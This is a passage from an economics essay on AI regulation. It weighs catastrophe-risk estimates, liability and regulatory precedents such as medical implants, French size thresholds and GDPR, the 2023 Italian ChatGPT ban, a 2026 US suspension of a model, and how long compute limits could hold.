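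Experience will not show in time whether the risk is low enough to run the AI. Jones's planner runs it if the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1%, but not if it is 2%. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is 96% at the lower risk and 92% at the higher one, so four such years hardly help to tell the two apart. It would take about 110 years without a catastrophe to triple the odds in favour of 1%. Better estimates have to come from tests, smaller accidents and an understanding of how the systems work.

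Some decisions need less precise numbers than others. In the example comparing release, delay and ban, waiting a year was best at any chance of harm above 0.7%, provided that people learned during that year whether the harm would occur.

### How fast does harm appear, and who pays for it?

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability that a disaster is coming, and assume that if one is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. If we treat the four years since ChatGPT's release as free of such a disaster, that probability should now be about 17%. If the average were two years instead, it should be about 3%. In Gans's example, a planner who expected to learn nothing more would withhold the AI at 17% and release it at 3%.

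The history of medical implants suggests that some harms take a decade or more to become clear, even when they are physical injuries that doctors can examine. Large chemical companies supplied polymers and silicone for implants during the 1970s and 1980s, but widespread problems with jaw and breast implants came to light only in the late 1980s (Galasso and Luo 2019, *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*). AI-aided theft could show up within days, whereas damage to schooling might take longer to appear than the implant problems did, so one rate of learning cannot describe all of AI's harms.

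The same history shows how much the share of harm that firms bear can vary. Vitek, the leading maker of the jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, and many patients sued its supplier DuPont instead. General Motors paid about $2.5 billion in penalties and settlements over faulty ignition switches linked to 124 deaths and 275 injuries. At $10 million per life, the harm from the deaths alone would be $1.24 billion. A large firm can therefore bear most or all of a harm that courts can trace to it. If an anonymous criminal uses an AI system to rob people, or if AI-generated news makes public debate worse, the developer may bear almost none of the harm.

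### What earlier rules did to innovation

After Vitek's bankruptcy, suppliers feared lawsuits over every kind of implant. Galasso and Luo compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others after 1990. American firms' patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could buy materials elsewhere more easily. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they did not design or make the implants, and patenting recovered four to five years later.

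Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, before subtracting any gains from fewer injuries. Gans cites a later version of the study, which puts the fall at 35%, and warns that even the prospect of regulation could delay AI.

An AI developer that sells one general model to many industries might refuse to supply the riskiest ones. The chemical companies lost little by leaving the implant market because implants made up only a small part of their sales. An AI developer might leave medicine for the same reason. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where this could happen.

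Liability does not always reduce innovation. Two large-sample studies found that higher liability risk was associated with more research spending or more patents. Galasso and Luo's later study of medical devices, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that lawsuits led to fewer new devices in the affected category but did not reduce firms' patenting. The lawsuits also appeared to make firms develop safer devices.

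Rules that apply only above a certain size can discourage firms from growing. French firms with at least 50 employees must create a works council, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* that the share of innovative firms falls sharply just below this threshold. Firms just below it also respond less than others when demand for their exports rises.

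They then used a growth model to estimate the effect on the whole economy. The rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7%, which lowers yearly growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The welfare loss is equivalent to at least 2.2% of consumption. Because the model treats the rules as a tax, it leaves out what employees gain from them.

AI rules can also have thresholds, such as the amount of computing used to train a model, and developers might stay just below them. But Aghion and colleagues found that the French rules reduced only the number of minor inventions. A firm that crosses a threshold has reason to go well beyond it, so such rules may discourage a developer less if it is planning a large advance.

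The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a closer precedent for its AI Act. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store. They found that about a third disappeared when the law took effect in May 2018, and that the number of new apps fell by 47%. They estimate that having fewer new apps would eventually reduce consumers' gains from apps by 32%, a figure that excludes any benefit from better privacy.

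Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself. Google announced new technical requirements for apps in December 2017 and later removed apps that developers had not updated. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March 2018, two months before the law took effect. Apple's store had no similar drop, losing about 8% of its apps before the law took effect and 10% in the following quarters.

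The law probably drove out some apps. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers and found that one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. But the estimate of a third is better treated as an upper limit. The dispute is hard to settle because the law covers any company that handles Europeans' data, which leaves few unaffected apps for comparison. A law on AI with the same reach would be just as hard to evaluate.

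The table shows how large an extinction risk a rule would have to eliminate to be worthwhile if it reduced everything AI adds by 5.7%, as in France, or by 36%, as with implants. It uses Jones's model of a single gamble, in which AI raises growth from 2% to 10%.

| Reduction in what AI adds | Growth only, γ = 1 | Growth only, γ = 2 | Growth and halved mortality, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
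| 36% | 13% | 0.8% | 11.5% |

If AI brings only faster growth and γ is 2, a rule that eliminates a 0.8% risk would be justified even if it caused a loss as large as the one for implants. If the rule also slows medical progress in the same proportion, it must eliminate about 15 times as much risk. The kind of progress a rule slows therefore matters more than the number of patents it prevents. The table probably overstates the loss, since a 36% fall in patents may reduce benefits by less than 36%.

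### What happened when governments suddenly banned an AI

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT from 31 March to 28 April 2023. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported that the output of Italian programmers fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), they replaced this result with one based on more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

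The new study compared Italy with Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after it. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change, although they did slightly less routine work. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two business days after the ban, perhaps because they no longer lost time to ChatGPT's mistakes. Other researchers compared 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal and found instead that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4%. So even the direction of the effect depends on the sample and the measure.

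The stock market reacted more strongly. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian firms whose work was more exposed to ChatGPT underperformed less exposed ones by about 9% during the ban. Lost output cannot explain this, because a firm worth 15 years of profits would lose only about 0.6% of its value if it earned nothing for a month. Investors may have feared longer restrictions, since the exposed firms had not recovered two months after the ban ended. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly, so the 9% is not an estimate of what the ban cost Italy.

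The United States imposed a more abrupt restriction on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The order also covered Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the government cited national security but did not publish the order. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

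In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used the interruption to measure what programmers lost. Hua followed 297 people who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used an older model, Opus 4.8, throughout. Most of the Fable 5 users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on a standard coding test.

Access to Fable 5 raised the share of proposed code changes that projects accepted within a week by 1.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −1.4 to +4.3, so access may have had no effect. The Fable 5 users also proposed about as many changes per day during the suspension as before the release.

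This measure could easily miss a real benefit. Projects had accepted about 93% of the group's changes before Fable 5 came out, which left little room for improvement. In a sample that Hua examined, the programmers themselves had approved 95% of the accepted changes, so acceptance is a weak measure of quality. The result suggests that briefly withholding the best model does programmers little harm when they have a good substitute. It does not show what losses a longer pause would cause, or whether the order prevented any harm.

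### Can governments enforce a limit, and for how long?

The June order took effect almost immediately. Fable 5's share of its users' labelled code changes fell from 82% to under 1%. Anthropic could cut off the model because it ran on servers the company controlled. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), legal commentators considered this the first use of export controls against access to a running AI model.

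Italy's ban was easier to avoid. Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative signs that Italians turned to virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country. Programmers could also legally use other AI tools, including GitHub's Copilot. The ban still changed some people's behaviour. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found, in the published version of *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, that financial analysts in Italy used AI less and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same firms.

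Governments have much less control over a model once anyone can download it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. The best downloadable models are about one terabyte, small enough to copy onto an ordinary hard drive. A few factories make almost all the advanced chips, and large data centres hold most of the computing power, so governments can police training more easily than use.

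Barnett's plan would ban training that uses more than a set amount of computation and move all large groups of chips into monitored data centres. But better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates of this reduction ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The table shows how long a limit would last if a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today.

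| Largest group of chips that escapes monitoring | Time until it is enough, threefold yearly reduction | Time until it is enough, sixtyfold yearly reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 1,000 | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 100 | 6.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 1 | 10.5 years | 2.8 years |

Faster chips, or training spread across several hidden sites, would shorten these times. A ban on large experiments might lengthen them by slowing the search for better methods. Barnett concludes that governments would probably also have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. Those restrictions would be harder to verify, especially in military laboratories.

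Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates restraint, and argues that governments should start monitoring chips now to keep the option of halting AI development. Erdil and Besiroglu cite the falling cost of training to argue that regulation may fail to prevent explosive growth, because it would need lasting global coordination. Both arguments imply that a limit on computing power will weaken unless governments keep tightening it.

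A ban that some people evade can be worse than no ban. In the earlier example, releasing the system was worth −60, a benefit of 100 minus an expected harm of 160. Suppose that honest users obey a ban and lose the whole benefit, but criminals obtain the system elsewhere and still cause some of the harm. If a tenth of the harm remains, the ban is worth −16. If half remains, it is worth −80. The ban is better than release only while it prevents more than five-eighths of the harm, so a ban that helps at first can become worse than release as copies spread or training gets cheaper.
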